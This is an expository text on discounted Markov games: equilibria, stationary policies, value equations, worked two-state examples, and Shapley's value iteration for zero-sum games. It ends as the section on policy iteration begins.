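# Markov games with discounted rewards: equilibrium policies and how they are computed and learned

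## What a Markov game is

A Markov game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who act repeatedly in a shared environment. At each step, the environment is in some state and all the players choose an action at the same time. Their combined choices determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. Each player tries to maximize its total reward over the course of play, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. Mathematicians and economists usually call this model a stochastic game. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li, Mguni and colleagues, 2023) lists uses that include advertising, pricing, fisheries, inspection and game-playing programs.

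A player in a Markov game faces two difficulties. An action that earns a high reward now may lead to a poor state later, and the other players, who pursue their own rewards, influence both the player's reward and the next state. Simpler models treat each difficulty separately.

### One player, or one state

A Markov game with a single player is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the part of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error). Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a small example in which a player moves along a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the player in place, and entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1. Walking right is the best plan from every cell, and it requires no memory or randomness. Neyman, in *From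 Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, proves that a single player always has a best plan of this kind when there are finitely many states and actions and later rewards count for less.

When a Markov game has only one state, the players have no future states to plan for, and each round is a matrix game. Each player picks an action without seeing the others' picks, and a table gives the rewards. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. Each cell lists the row player's reward first.

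| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

Row's best action depends on what Column does. Row does better with the stag if Column goes for the stag (a reward of 4 rather than 3), and with the hare if Column goes for the hare (3 rather than 1). Each of these is a best response, meaning an action that maximises Row's reward while Column's action stays fixed.

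A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player gains by changing alone. The stag hunt has three equilibria. Both hunters can hunt stag, both can hunt hare, or each can independently hunt stag with probability 2/3. In the third, the expected payoff is 3 from hunting hare and 4 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 3 from hunting stag, so neither hunter gains by changing this probability. Each hunter's expected payoff is 4 in the first equilibrium and 3 in the other two, but the definition does not favour any of them.

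Approximate equilibria matter as much as exact ones in practice. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. If Row hunts the stag while Column hunts the hare, Row could gain 2 by switching and Column could gain 1, so this combination is an ε-equilibrium only when ε is at least 2.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite matrix game has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have none without randomising, because an opponent who predicts a player's choice can beat it. The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors has both players choosing each action with probability 1/3.

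### The parts of the model

The full definition puts states and players together. In the form that Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, teaches it, a Markov game consists of:

- players, numbered 1 to m;
- a finite set S of states;
- for each player i, a finite set Aᵢ of actions (one action from each player makes up a joint action, a);
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ when the players take joint action a in state s;
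- for each player i, a reward function rᵢ(s, a);
- a discount factor γ (gamma), a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count;
- a probability distribution for the state in which play starts.

The game is called "Markov" because the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and joint action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. When m = 1, the game is a Markov decision process. When there is only one state, it is a matrix game that the same players repeat forever, and if γ is also 0, only the first round counts, so it reduces to the one-shot game. Markov games therefore have all the difficulties of matrix games.

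Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, uses a simplified soccer game as an example, with two players on a four-by-five grid. The players stand on different squares and one of them has the ball, so there are 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 possible states. Each player has five actions (north, south, east, west and stand still), which makes 25 joint actions.

In each round, both players see the board, and each picks an action without knowing the other's. The two moves take effect in random order, so the same board and pair of moves can lead to different boards. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player gets the ball. If the ball-carrier steps into the goal, that player gains a point and the opponent loses one. The board then resets, and the ball goes to either player at random. The next round begins from the new board.

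Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools* describes the classical model, in which every player also learns the joint action after each round. Players who learn on their own often lack that information. Chess and backgammon are also Markov games, since a player can have just one available action in states where it is the other player's turn. A Markov game is turn-based if only one player has a real choice in each state.

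### Policies

A policy is a player's complete rule for choosing actions, and policies differ in what the rule takes into account. A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far, every state and every joint action. In soccer it might guard the side on which the opponent last attacked. A time-dependent policy uses only the current state and the number of the step, so it might attack harder as the final whistle approaches. A stationary policy uses the current state alone and does the same thing, or rolls the same dice, each time a given board comes up. (Farina and Sorin both call the time-dependent kind "Markov" or "Markovian", which is easy to misread, since a Markov game allows all of these policies.)

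A stationary policy for the soccer game is a table with 760 rows of five probabilities. A time-dependent policy needs a new table for every step. A history-dependent policy needs an entry for every possible history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps played.

A policy can also be pure, specifying one action in each situation, or randomised. Littman describes a soccer board on which a clever defender can indefinitely block any fixed choice by the attacker. The attacker can be sure of an eventual opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving south.

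A player can randomise by drawing one complete pure plan before the game starts, or by drawing an action at each step. Sorin notes that, by Kuhn's theorem, the two methods are equivalent for a player who remembers everything it has done and seen, so we need only consider step-by-step randomising.

When the players randomize independently of one another, their joint policy is a product policy. A Nash equilibrium is always a product policy. If the players could all observe the same random signal, they could coordinate in ways that independent randomization does not allow.

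In a discounted game without a last step, the future from a given state is the same whether play reaches it at step 5 or step 500, which is why it is reasonable to look for equilibria in stationary policies. Stationary policies would be a poor choice in a game with a known last step. Farina points out that good play there usually depends on how much time is left, and near the end it makes little sense to give up reward to reach a better state.

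### What the discount factor means

A player who receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … has a discounted total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the player's value is the expectation of this total. A reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 percent of its undiscounted value when γ = 0.9, about 90 percent when γ = 0.99, and about 0.1 percent when γ = 0.5. If no reward exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

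The discount factor γ can be read as a measure of impatience. In *Uptake of Diagnostic Tests by Livestock Farmers*, which models farmers' decisions as a two-state game, γ is the weight of next year's payoff relative to this year's.

The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that play continues after each step, with rewards keeping their full value. Play then gets as far as t steps ahead with probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted total. Lloyd Shapley, who introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), used stopping probabilities of this kind, but let them vary with the state and the actions as long as they were never zero. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* derive an upper bound of M/s on the expected total, where M is the largest payoff and s is the smallest stopping probability. If the stopping probability is always 0.1,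 the bound is 10M, the same as for γ = 0.9. Littman relied on this equivalence when he tested his soccer players, giving each step a 0.1 chance of ending the game in a draw.

For a player who maximises expected reward, the mathematics is the same whether γ represents impatience or the chance that the game continues. The two readings do lead to different arguments about what γ should be. Players could reasonably differ in how impatient they are, whereas the chance that the game continues depends on the environment and is the same for everyone.

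If γ is set to 1 in an endless game, the total reward may be infinite. Littman notes that some undiscounted games have no optimal policy, because a player always does better by delaying a risky action a little longer. Long-run average reward is a workable alternative, but near-optimal play may then depend on the entire history, even with only two opposed players.

### Cutting an endless game short

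Discounting also makes an infinitely long game close to a finite one. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a player's rewards after the first H steps are worth at most γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ/(1 − γ). *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) proves this bound for all policies.

The size of that remainder depends on how values are scaled. Neyman and Sorin multiply every value by (1 − γ), which makes it a weighted average of the rewards, between 0 and 1 for any γ. Farina, Littman and Barakat (2025), in *Introduction to Stochastic Games and Multi-Agent RL*, leave the total unscaled. Garrido-Merchán normalises values for repeated games but not for Markov games. The choice doesn't affect which policies are equilibria, because it rescales every value by the same factor. But an error of 0.01 in the normalised values is an error of 0.1 in the unscaled ones at γ = 0.9, and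 of 1 at γ = 0.99, so anyone comparing the running times of two algorithms has to check which scale each one uses.

On the normalised scale, the remainder is at most γᴴ. Since γ ≤ e^(−(1 − γ)), this is at most e^(−(1 − γ)H), which is no more than ε once H reaches ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ). Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, cut off the game at this point. For γ = 0.9 and an error of 1 percent, the cutoff is 4.605/0.1, or about 46 steps. On the raw scale, it is ln(1/((1 − γ)ε))/(1 − γ).

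| γ | Largest raw total | Steps for an error of 0.01, normalised | Steps for an error of 0.01, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 46 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 461 | 921 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,605 | 11,513 |

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the raw scale and allows only half of the error to come from cutting the game short, leaving the other half for mistakes in solving the shortened game. This raises the figure for γ = 0.9 from 69 to 76.

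An equilibrium of the shortened game is an approximate equilibrium of the endless one. If the players follow an exact equilibrium for H steps and then act arbitrarily, a player who deviates cannot gain over the first H steps, by the definition of equilibrium, and can gain at most the discounted rewards that remain after that. With H = 46 and γ = 0.9, this gain is at most about 0.8 percent of the largest possible value.

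The shortened game also has an obvious solution method, backward induction. At the last step each state is a matrix game, so one finds an equilibrium for each. The resulting values, multiplied by γ, are then used in the payoff tables for the step before, and so on back to the start. For soccer this means solving 760 × 46 = 34,960 five-by-five matrix games. The result is a time-dependent policy with 46 separate tables, and the method provides no way to merge them into the single table of a stationary policy.

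### Where the model came from

In 1953 Shapley proved that two players with exactly opposed rewards have an equilibrium in stationary policies. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes the model in his paper as the first general dynamic model of a game. In 1964 Arlington Fink and M. Takahashi extended the existence of stationary equilibria to any finite number of players with any rewards. Littman's 1994 paper brought the model into machine learning. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls wanting a program to play a video game called "sumo" and realising that a good player would need some randomness to fool its opponent, which the reinforcement learning method of the day could not supply. He learned only afterwards that "stochastic games" was the better-known name, and that Shapley's 1953 convergence results were older than the Markov decision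 process, which dates from 1957. He had limited the 1994 paper to two opposed players, expecting to have something on mixed interests by the next deadline. After several more papers on mixed interests, he wrote that it was still not clear whether that case can be meaningfully solved.

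## How one player's expected reward depends on the other players' policies

When every player follows a stationary policy, each player's value can be found by solving a set of linear equations. The other players' policies affect both the expected immediate rewards and the state transition probabilities in those equations.

### Values for a fixed joint policy

Write π(a | s) for the probability that the players together take joint action a in state s. Under a product policy, this is the product of the players' separate probabilities. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, define player i's value by a pair of equations:

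Vᵢ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Qᵢ(s, a)

Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the action value, the discounted reward player i expects if the players take joint action a in state s and follow π from then on. The value of a state depends on the values of the states that may follow it, which can include the state itself.

There is one unknown per state, so ordinary linear algebra solves the system. Let rᵢ be the vector of player i's average reward in each state under π, and let P be the matrix of average transition probabilities from each state to each other state. The two equations combine into Vᵢ = rᵢ + γPVᵢ, and the solution is

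Vᵢ = (I − γP)⁻¹ rᵢ

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when γ is below 1, because it equals the convergent series I + γP + γ²P² + …. The entries of Pᵗ are the probabilities of being in each state t steps from now. So the inverse matrix lists, for every starting state, the expected discounted number of visits to every state, and each of its rows adds up to 1/(1 − γ). A player's value is the number of visits to each state times the average reward there, summed over the states.

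All players share the same matrix P and differ only in the rewards they receive on each visit to a state. When another player changes its policy, it can change both the reward player i receives in a state and how often play reaches that state.

### The keep-or-send game

Zinkevich and colleagues give a two-state game in which this dependence can be worked out by hand. They built it to show that the value-iteration methods of the time could not find stationary equilibria in every Markov game. The states can be pictured as who holds a ball, player 1 in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. The holder either keeps the ball or sends it across, and the other player has no choice to make. The discount factor is 3/4.

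| Who holds the ball | Action | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 (state 1) | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 (state 1) | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Player 2 (state 2) | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Player 2 (state 2) | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 earns a reward while it holds the ball and a larger one while player 2 holds it. Player 2 most wants to receive the ball repeatedly, which requires giving it back.

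Let p be the probability that player 1 sends and q the probability that player 2 sends. Player 1's reward vector is (1 − p, 3(1 − q)). The transition matrix has rows (1 − p, p) and (q, 1 − q). Inverting I − γP shows that play from state 1 makes 4(1 + 3q)/(1 + 3p + 3q) discounted visits to state 1 and 12p/(1 + 3p + 3q) to state 2, which add up to 4 whatever the policies are. Multiplying by the rewards gives

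V₁(1) = [4(1 + 3q)(1 − p) + 36p(1 − q)] / (1 + 3p + 3q)

Player 2's probability q appears in both the reward and the visit counts. If player 1 always sends, its value from state 1 is 9 when player 2 always keeps and 0 when player 2 always sends. If player 2's sending returned the ball but still gave player 1 the full reward of 3, player 1's value would instead be 36/7, or about 5.14. The drop from 9 to 36/7 therefore comes from the change in visits, and the remaining drop to 0 comes from the missing reward.

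### Best responses when the others' policies are fixed

Now fix the policies of everyone except player i. In each state, average player i's reward and the transition probabilities over what the others might do:

r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means "everyone but i", and both sums run over the others' joint actions. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) calls the "averaged" MDP. Garrido-Merchán proves that the optimal policies of this MDP are exactly player i's best responses.

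When the other players' policies depend only on the current state, player i, like any single decision-maker, has a stationary, deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* points out that no history-dependent policy does better. This is because two histories that end in the same state leave player i with the same decision problem. Randomising doesn't help either, because the value of a mixture of actions is an average of their values, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

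There is also a simple test for whether a policy is a best response. The advantage of an action is the amount by which taking it once, and then returning to the current policy, beats the current policy:

Āᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − Vᵢ(s)

where Q̄ᵢ is the action value averaged over the others' choices. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) proves, for players who minimise costs, that a policy is a best response exactly when no single action improves on it in any state. For rewards, this means that no advantage is positive. In Littman's soccer game the test takes 760 × 5 = 3,800 comparisons, whereas a player has 5⁷⁶⁰ deterministic stationary policies.

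If the others use memory, player i can often treat that memory as part of the state. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that when the opponents in a repeated game look back a fixed number of rounds, some best response looks back no further than they do. With two players, two actions each and a three-round memory, there are 4³ = 64 possible three-round histories to plan for. The problem is harder if the others' memories are hidden, because player i then has to infer part of the state from what it observes. Garrido-Merchán classes this as a partially observable decision process.

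### Best responses that go round in a circle

In the keep-or-send game, each player has two deterministic stationary policies, so there are four policy pairs to check. Each cell below gives a player's value from state 1, then from state 2.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's values | Player 2's values | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | keep | 4, 12 | 0, 4 | player 1, by sending |
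| send | keep | 9, 12 | 6, 4 | player 2, by sending |
| send | send | 0, 0 | 6.86, 5.14 | player 1, by keeping |
| keep | send | 4, 3 | 0, 0 | player 2, by keeping |

If both players keep, player 1 earns 1 per round from state 1, for a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4, or 3 per round from state 2, for a total of 12. If player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, player 1 earns nothing in the first round. The rewards from the second round on total 12, which is discounted once to 3/4 × 12 = 9.

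Each switch leads to the next row, and the last leads back to the first, so no pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium from both states. Both players must randomise in any stationary equilibrium, because if one player's policy were deterministic, the other's only best reply would also be deterministic, and no such pair is an equilibrium.

A player randomises in equilibrium only if its actions have equal value. For player 1 in state 1, keeping is worth 1 + ¾V₁(1) and sending is worth ¾V₁(2), and both must equal V₁(1). The first condition gives V₁(1) = 4 and the second gives V₁(2) = 16/3. But V₁(2) also depends on what player 2 does in state 2:

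V₁(2) = (1 − q)(3 + ¾ × 16/3) + q(¾ × 4) = 7 − 4q

Setting this equal to 16/3 gives q = 5/12. The same steps for player 2 give V₂(2) = 4 and V₂(1) = 16/3. V₂(1) also equals 4(1 − p) + 6p = 4 + 2p, so p = 2/3. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

In equilibrium, each player's sending probability makes the other player indifferent. If player 1's reward for keeping the ball rises from 1 to 1.5, player 2's sending probability therefore falls from 5/12 to 2/9, while player 1's stays at 2/3.

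Zinkevich and colleagues find it surprising that this game needs randomness. Both players always know the state and they never choose at the same moment, so neither has a choice to hide from the other, as they would in rock-paper-scissors. The game needs randomness because the policies have to be stationary. If there were a known last step, backward induction would give a deterministic equilibrium, since only one player has a choice at each step and could take its better action, but that action could change from one step to the next.

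### When the others are still learning

The reduction to a single-player problem holds only while the other players' policies stay fixed. If those players are also learning, r̄ᵢ and P̄ᵢ change during training, and the best response changes with them. Garrido-Merchán describes three consequences. First, the standard convergence guarantee for Q-learning, a method that estimates action values from experience, no longer applies. Second, stored experience comes from a joint policy that the players no longer use. Third, the learner's estimates average over a changing mix of opponents' policies, so they may not match the values of any fixed game.

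The keep-or-send game shows how much reward a player can lose through the last of these. Suppose player 2 always sends during the first half of player 1's training and always keeps during the second half, with equally many visits to state 2 in each. The pooled data look as though player 2 sends half the time. Against such an opponent, always keeping is worth 4 from state 1 and always sending is worth 3.27, so player 1 concludes that it should keep, even though sending would be worth 9 against player 2's current policy of always keeping.

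More data of the same kind would not correct the mistake, and discarding the old data makes the players cycle through best responses again. Such cycling can happen even when the players' interests are exactly opposed. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, recount a 1990 result by Anne Condon for games in which one player chooses at a time. Two players who compute exact best responses in every episode can cycle forever, but the process converges if one improves its policy step by step while the other best-responds.

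Learning from hindsight is also harder than in a matrix game, where a player who knows what the others did in each round can work out what a different action would have earned. In a Markov game, a different policy would have led to different states, and those states would also have depended on what the others were doing. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* identifies this as a central obstacle to applying the learning methods that work for matrix games to Markov games.

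### Values are not linear in a player's own policy

In a matrix game with the others' play fixed, a player's expected payoff is linear in its own action probabilities, so playing each of two actions half the time earns the average of what they earn separately. Linearity fails in a Markov game because a player's policy also affects which states the player reaches later.

If player 2 always keeps, the formula for player 1's value from state 1 becomes

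V₁(1) = (1 + 8p) / (0.25 + 0.75p)

This is 4 at p = 0 and 9 at p = 1, but at p = 1/2 it is 8, well above the average of 6.5. The curve is concave, meaning that it bends downwards. Player 1 has to send only once to reach the state where it earns 3 a round forever, and a player who sends half the time will do that soon. If player 2 always sends, the formula is

V₁(1) = (1 − p) / (0.25 + 0.1875p)

which falls from 4 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1. At p = 1/2 it is 1.45, below the average of 2, so this curve is convex. When player 2 sends with its equilibrium probability of 5/12, V₁(1) is 4 for every p.

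A player who tosses a coin once to decide between always keeping and always sending would earn exactly the average. This is consistent with Kuhn's theorem, because to reproduce the single toss by randomising at each step, the player would have to remember its first action and repeat it, which a stationary policy cannot do.

The lack of concavity could be a serious problem for learning, because many algorithms improve a policy by small steps. On a general non-concave function, such steps can end at a point that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. This can't happen to player 1 in the keep-or-send game. Player 1 controls only one state, so its value is a ratio of two linear functions of p, and such a ratio always increases, always decreases or stays constant. The case of a player who controls many states requires a more general argument.

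### Why small improvements are enough for one player

The argument begins with an identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002 for a single decision-maker, known as the performance-difference lemma. Suppose player i replaces its policy πᵢ with π′ᵢ while the others stay as they are. Let D′(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s under the new policy. Then

gain in value = Σₛ D′(s) Σ π′ᵢ(aᵢ | s) Āᵢ(s, aᵢ)

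where the inner sum runs over player i's actions and the advantages belong to the old policy. To see why, let player i follow the new policy for t steps and then return to the old one. Extending the new policy by one more step changes the value by γᵗ times the expected advantage at that step, and adding up these changes for all t gives the identity.

The identity can be checked on the pair (send, keep), under which player 2's value is 6 from state 1 and 4 from state 2. If player 2 sends once from state 2 and then goes back to keeping, its value is ¾ × 6 = 4.5, so sending has an advantage of 0.5. If player 2 always sends, the discounted number of visits to state 2, starting from state 2, is 16/7. By the identity, the gain should be 16/7 × 0.5 = 8/7, which matches the rise in player 2's value from 4 to 36/7.

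The effect of a small change obeys almost the same formula. If player i shifts its policy slightly towards π′ᵢ, the initial rate of improvement is the same sum with D(s), the visits under the *old* policy, in place of D′(s). Let C be the largest ratio D′(s)/D(s) in any state. *Gradient play in stochastic games* combines the two formulas into an inequality known as gradient domination:

gain from any change of policy ≤ C × (largest initial rate of improvement)

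So if no small change to player i's policy improves that player's value, no large change does either, and the policy is a best response. This requires C to be finite, which is guaranteed if every policy visits every state with positive probability.

If play never starts in some states, a policy can be suboptimal even though no small change improves it at first order. Suppose a single player starts in room A, where it can stay or go to room B, and neither choice gives a reward. In B it can take a reward of 1 or leave it, and then it returns to A. Its policy is to stay in A and to leave the reward in B. Going to B slightly more often gains nothing while the player still leaves the reward there, and taking the reward more often gains nothing while the player never reaches B. No small change therefore helps at first order, but always going to B and taking the reward would give a total discounted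 reward of 12/7 at γ = 3/4. If play sometimes started in B, taking the reward slightly more often would raise the expected reward at first order.

Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, note that a random start with some chance of every state is enough, and that C is then at most 1/((1 − γ) × the smallest starting probability). This bound is 8 for the keep-or-send game with both starts equally likely, and 7,600 for soccer with γ = 0.9 and all 760 boards equally likely. The inequality can be very loose. If player 2 switches from keep to send in the pair (send, keep), with both starts equally likely, C is 4 and the initial rate is 1.75, so the inequality allows a gain of up to 7, while the true gain is 1.

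For a single player, gradient domination means that a policy is optimal if no small change improves it. With several players, it means that their policies form a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain from a small change to its own policy alone. It doesn't guarantee that players who all keep making small improvements will reach an equilibrium. In the keep-or-send game, player 1 gains by sending more often whenever q is below 5/12, and player 2 gains by sending more often whenever p is above 2/3. Following these incentives moves the pair (p, q) around the equilibrium rather than straight towards it.

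### The equilibrium gap

The equilibrium gap measures how far a joint policy is from equilibrium. Player i's gap is the most it could gain by changing its own policy:

gapᵢ(π) = max over π′ᵢ of Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)

and the gap of the joint policy is the largest gap of any player. A product policy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when its gap is zero, and an ε-equilibrium exactly when its gap is at most ε. Some researchers add up the players' gaps instead of taking the largest, and Garrido-Merchán gives the name NashConv to the sum. Barakat defines Nash regret as the average of the largest gap over a learning run. If that average is at most ε, at least one of the joint policies along the way was an ε-equilibrium.

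Computing the gap requires solving each player's single-player problem. The performance-difference identity gives an upper bound that takes less computation. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* (2022) shows that the gap is at most the largest advantage of any player in any state, divided by 1 − γ. For (send, keep), this bound is 0.5/0.25 = 2.

The gap also depends on where play starts.

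| Player 1, player 2 | Gap from state 1 | Gap from state 2 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep, keep | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| send, keep | 0.86 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| send, send | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| keep, send | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If play always starts in state 1, the pair (keep, send) has a gap of zero and is a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 keeps the ball because player 2 would send it straight back. But player 2 never has to carry out that plan, and would do better to keep the ball if it ever got it. A Markov perfect equilibrium rules out such plans by requiring a zero gap from every state. Here, only the randomised pair (2/3, 5/12) meets that requirement. Rounding its probabilities to 0.7 and 0.4 produces a gap of about 0.06.

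A small gap does not mean that the players are doing well. At the randomised equilibrium, player 1's values from the two states are 4 and 5.33, and player 2's are 5.33 and 4. Under (send, keep), player 1's values are 9 and 12 and player 2's are 6 and 4, so neither player is worse off from either state and player 1 earns more than twice as much. But (send, keep) is not an equilibrium, because player 2 can raise its value from 4 to 5.14 by sending the ball back, which leaves player 1 with nothing.

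## Two players with opposed rewards: the value of the game and how to compute it

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is an equal loss for the other, so a single number describes how both are doing. We call the players Row and Column and count rewards from Row's side, so Column tries to keep Row's discounted total as low as possible. All equilibria give Row the same value, which a player can compute by repeatedly solving small matrix games.

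### The minimax theorem

Consider first a matrix game played once, in which Row receives A(i, j) when it takes action i and Column takes action j. Suppose Row has to announce its probabilities x before Column picks its own probabilities y. Row does best to choose the x whose worst case is highest, which secures

max over x of min over y of Σ x(i) A(i, j) y(j)

If Column has to announce first, Row gets the min over y of the max over x instead. Announcing first is never an advantage, so the max-min cannot exceed the min-max. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the max-min is −1 and the min-max is 1 if the players may not randomise, and both are 0 if they may. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two are equal in every finite matrix game when the players may randomise. This common number is the value of the matrix game, val(A).

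The proof uses a separating hyperplane. Column's possible mixes produce a convex set of payoff vectors, each with one entry per action of Row's. For any number c, Column can hold Row to c if some vector in the set has no entry above c. Otherwise, a hyperplane separates the set from the region where every entry is at most c. Because that region extends downwards without limit, the hyperplane's coefficients cannot be negative, and after scaling they are probabilities. If Row chooses its actions with these probabilities, it earns more than c whatever Column does. One of these two cases holds for every c, so the max-min and the min-max must be equal.

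Therefore, a pair of mixes is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each mix is optimal in this worst-case sense. Any optimal mix for Row forms an equilibrium with any optimal mix for Column, so the players, unlike the stag hunters, do not have to agree on which equilibrium to play.

Finding an optimal mix is a linear program, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Row chooses a mix x and a number v to maximise v, subject to x earning at least v against each of Column's actions. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* recounts that the polynomial-time algorithms known until November 2026 needed more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the matrix had more digits. OpenAI then published an algorithm whose operation count depends only on the size of the problem.

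Small games can be solved by hand. If the rows of the matrix are (a, 0) and (0, 1) with a positive, and Row plays top with probability p, Row earns pa against left and 1 − p against right. The two are equal at p = 1/(1 + a), so the value is a/(1 + a).

### Shapley's operator

Shapley's method for a Markov game is to replace the future with one number per state. Let v(s) be a guess at what Row can expect from state s onwards. Then the choice facing the players in s is a matrix game with entries

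r(s, a, b) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′)

(Tv)(s) denotes the value of this game. The operator T turns a guess v for the values of all the states into a new guess, and applying it repeatedly is called value iteration. Value iteration started from 0 is the same calculation as backward induction in a shortened game. Littman's learning algorithm, minimax-Q, uses the same operator but estimates the matrix entries from experience.

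Value iteration converges because T is a contraction. Suppose two guesses v and w differ by at most δ in every state. The entries of the corresponding matrices then differ by at most γδ, since the guesses enter only through an average multiplied by γ. The values of these matrices also differ by at most γδ, because each player can keep its old mix and lose no more than that. So Tv and Tw differ by at most γδ in every state. Since γ < 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that T has exactly one fixed point, v*, and that value iteration converges to it from any starting guess.

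Both players can secure v* by using, in each state, an optimal mix for the matrix game built from v*. If Row does this, Row's expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of v* at the next state is at least v*(s), whatever Column does. Applying this n times shows that Row's first n discounted rewards, plus γⁿ times v* at the state then reached, have an expected total of at least v*(s). The last term vanishes as n grows, so Row secures v*(s). By the same argument, Column can hold Row to v*(s). These policies are a Markov perfect equilibrium because they are optimal from every state.

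If the game is also turn-based, each matrix has only one row or one column, and its value is the maximum or minimum of its entries, so both players have deterministic optimal policies. The keep-or-send game was also turn-based, but its stationary equilibrium required randomized policies because the players' interests were only partly opposed.

### A worked example

Take a game with one live state and γ = 1/2. If the players choose top and left, Row earns 1 and they play again. Any other pair of actions ends the game, with a reward of 1 for bottom and right and 0 for the other two. If v is the guess for the live state, the matrix has rows (1 + v/2, 0) and (0, 1). Its value, from the formula above with a = 1 + v/2, is

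Tv = (2 + v)/(4 + v)

Starting from 0, value iteration gives 0.500, 0.556, 0.561 and 0.5615. The fixed point solves v² + 3v − 2 = 0, so v* = (√17 − 3)/2, or about 0.56155. The value is irrational even though γ and every reward and transition probability in the game are rational. At the fixed point, Row plays top with probability 1 − v*, about 0.438, and Column plays left with the same probability.

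The error shrinks about tenfold per step here, much faster than the guaranteed factor of γ = 1/2. Near the fixed point, a change in v affects the next step only if play continues, which happens with probability 0.438² ≈ 0.19, and discounting halves that effect to about 0.096. The factor γ is the worst case, which applies to games that rarely end.

### From a small residual to a small gap

In practice one stops after finitely many steps, without knowing v*. What one can measure is the Bellman residual, the largest difference between Tv(s) and v(s) over the states. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, prove that if both players adopt optimal mixes for the matrices built from v, their policies are an ε-equilibrium with

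ε = 2γ/(1 − γ) × (Bellman residual of v)

To see why, we can compare what Row gets if both players keep these policies, if only Row switches to a best response, and if only Column does. Each of these three values is the fixed point of its own γ-contraction. All three contractions send v to Tv, because the mixes are optimal in the matrices built from v. Each fixed point's distance from Tv is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the residual, so any two of the values differ by at most twice that.

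In the example, the third guess is 23/41 and its residual is 0.00052. With γ = 1/2 the bound is twice the residual, so neither player can gain more than 0.00104 by deviating. The true gap is about 0.00009.

The bound also shows how many steps are enough. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the iteration starts from 0, the residual after k steps is at most γᵏ. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 on the raw scale then takes 72 steps for γ = 0.9, 985 for γ = 0.99 and about 12,200 for γ = 0.999.

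### Policy iteration and its failures

Value iteration solves a matrix game in every state and uses the results to extend the lookahead by only one step. Policy iteration makes more use of each solution by computing the long-run value of the policies it has just found.

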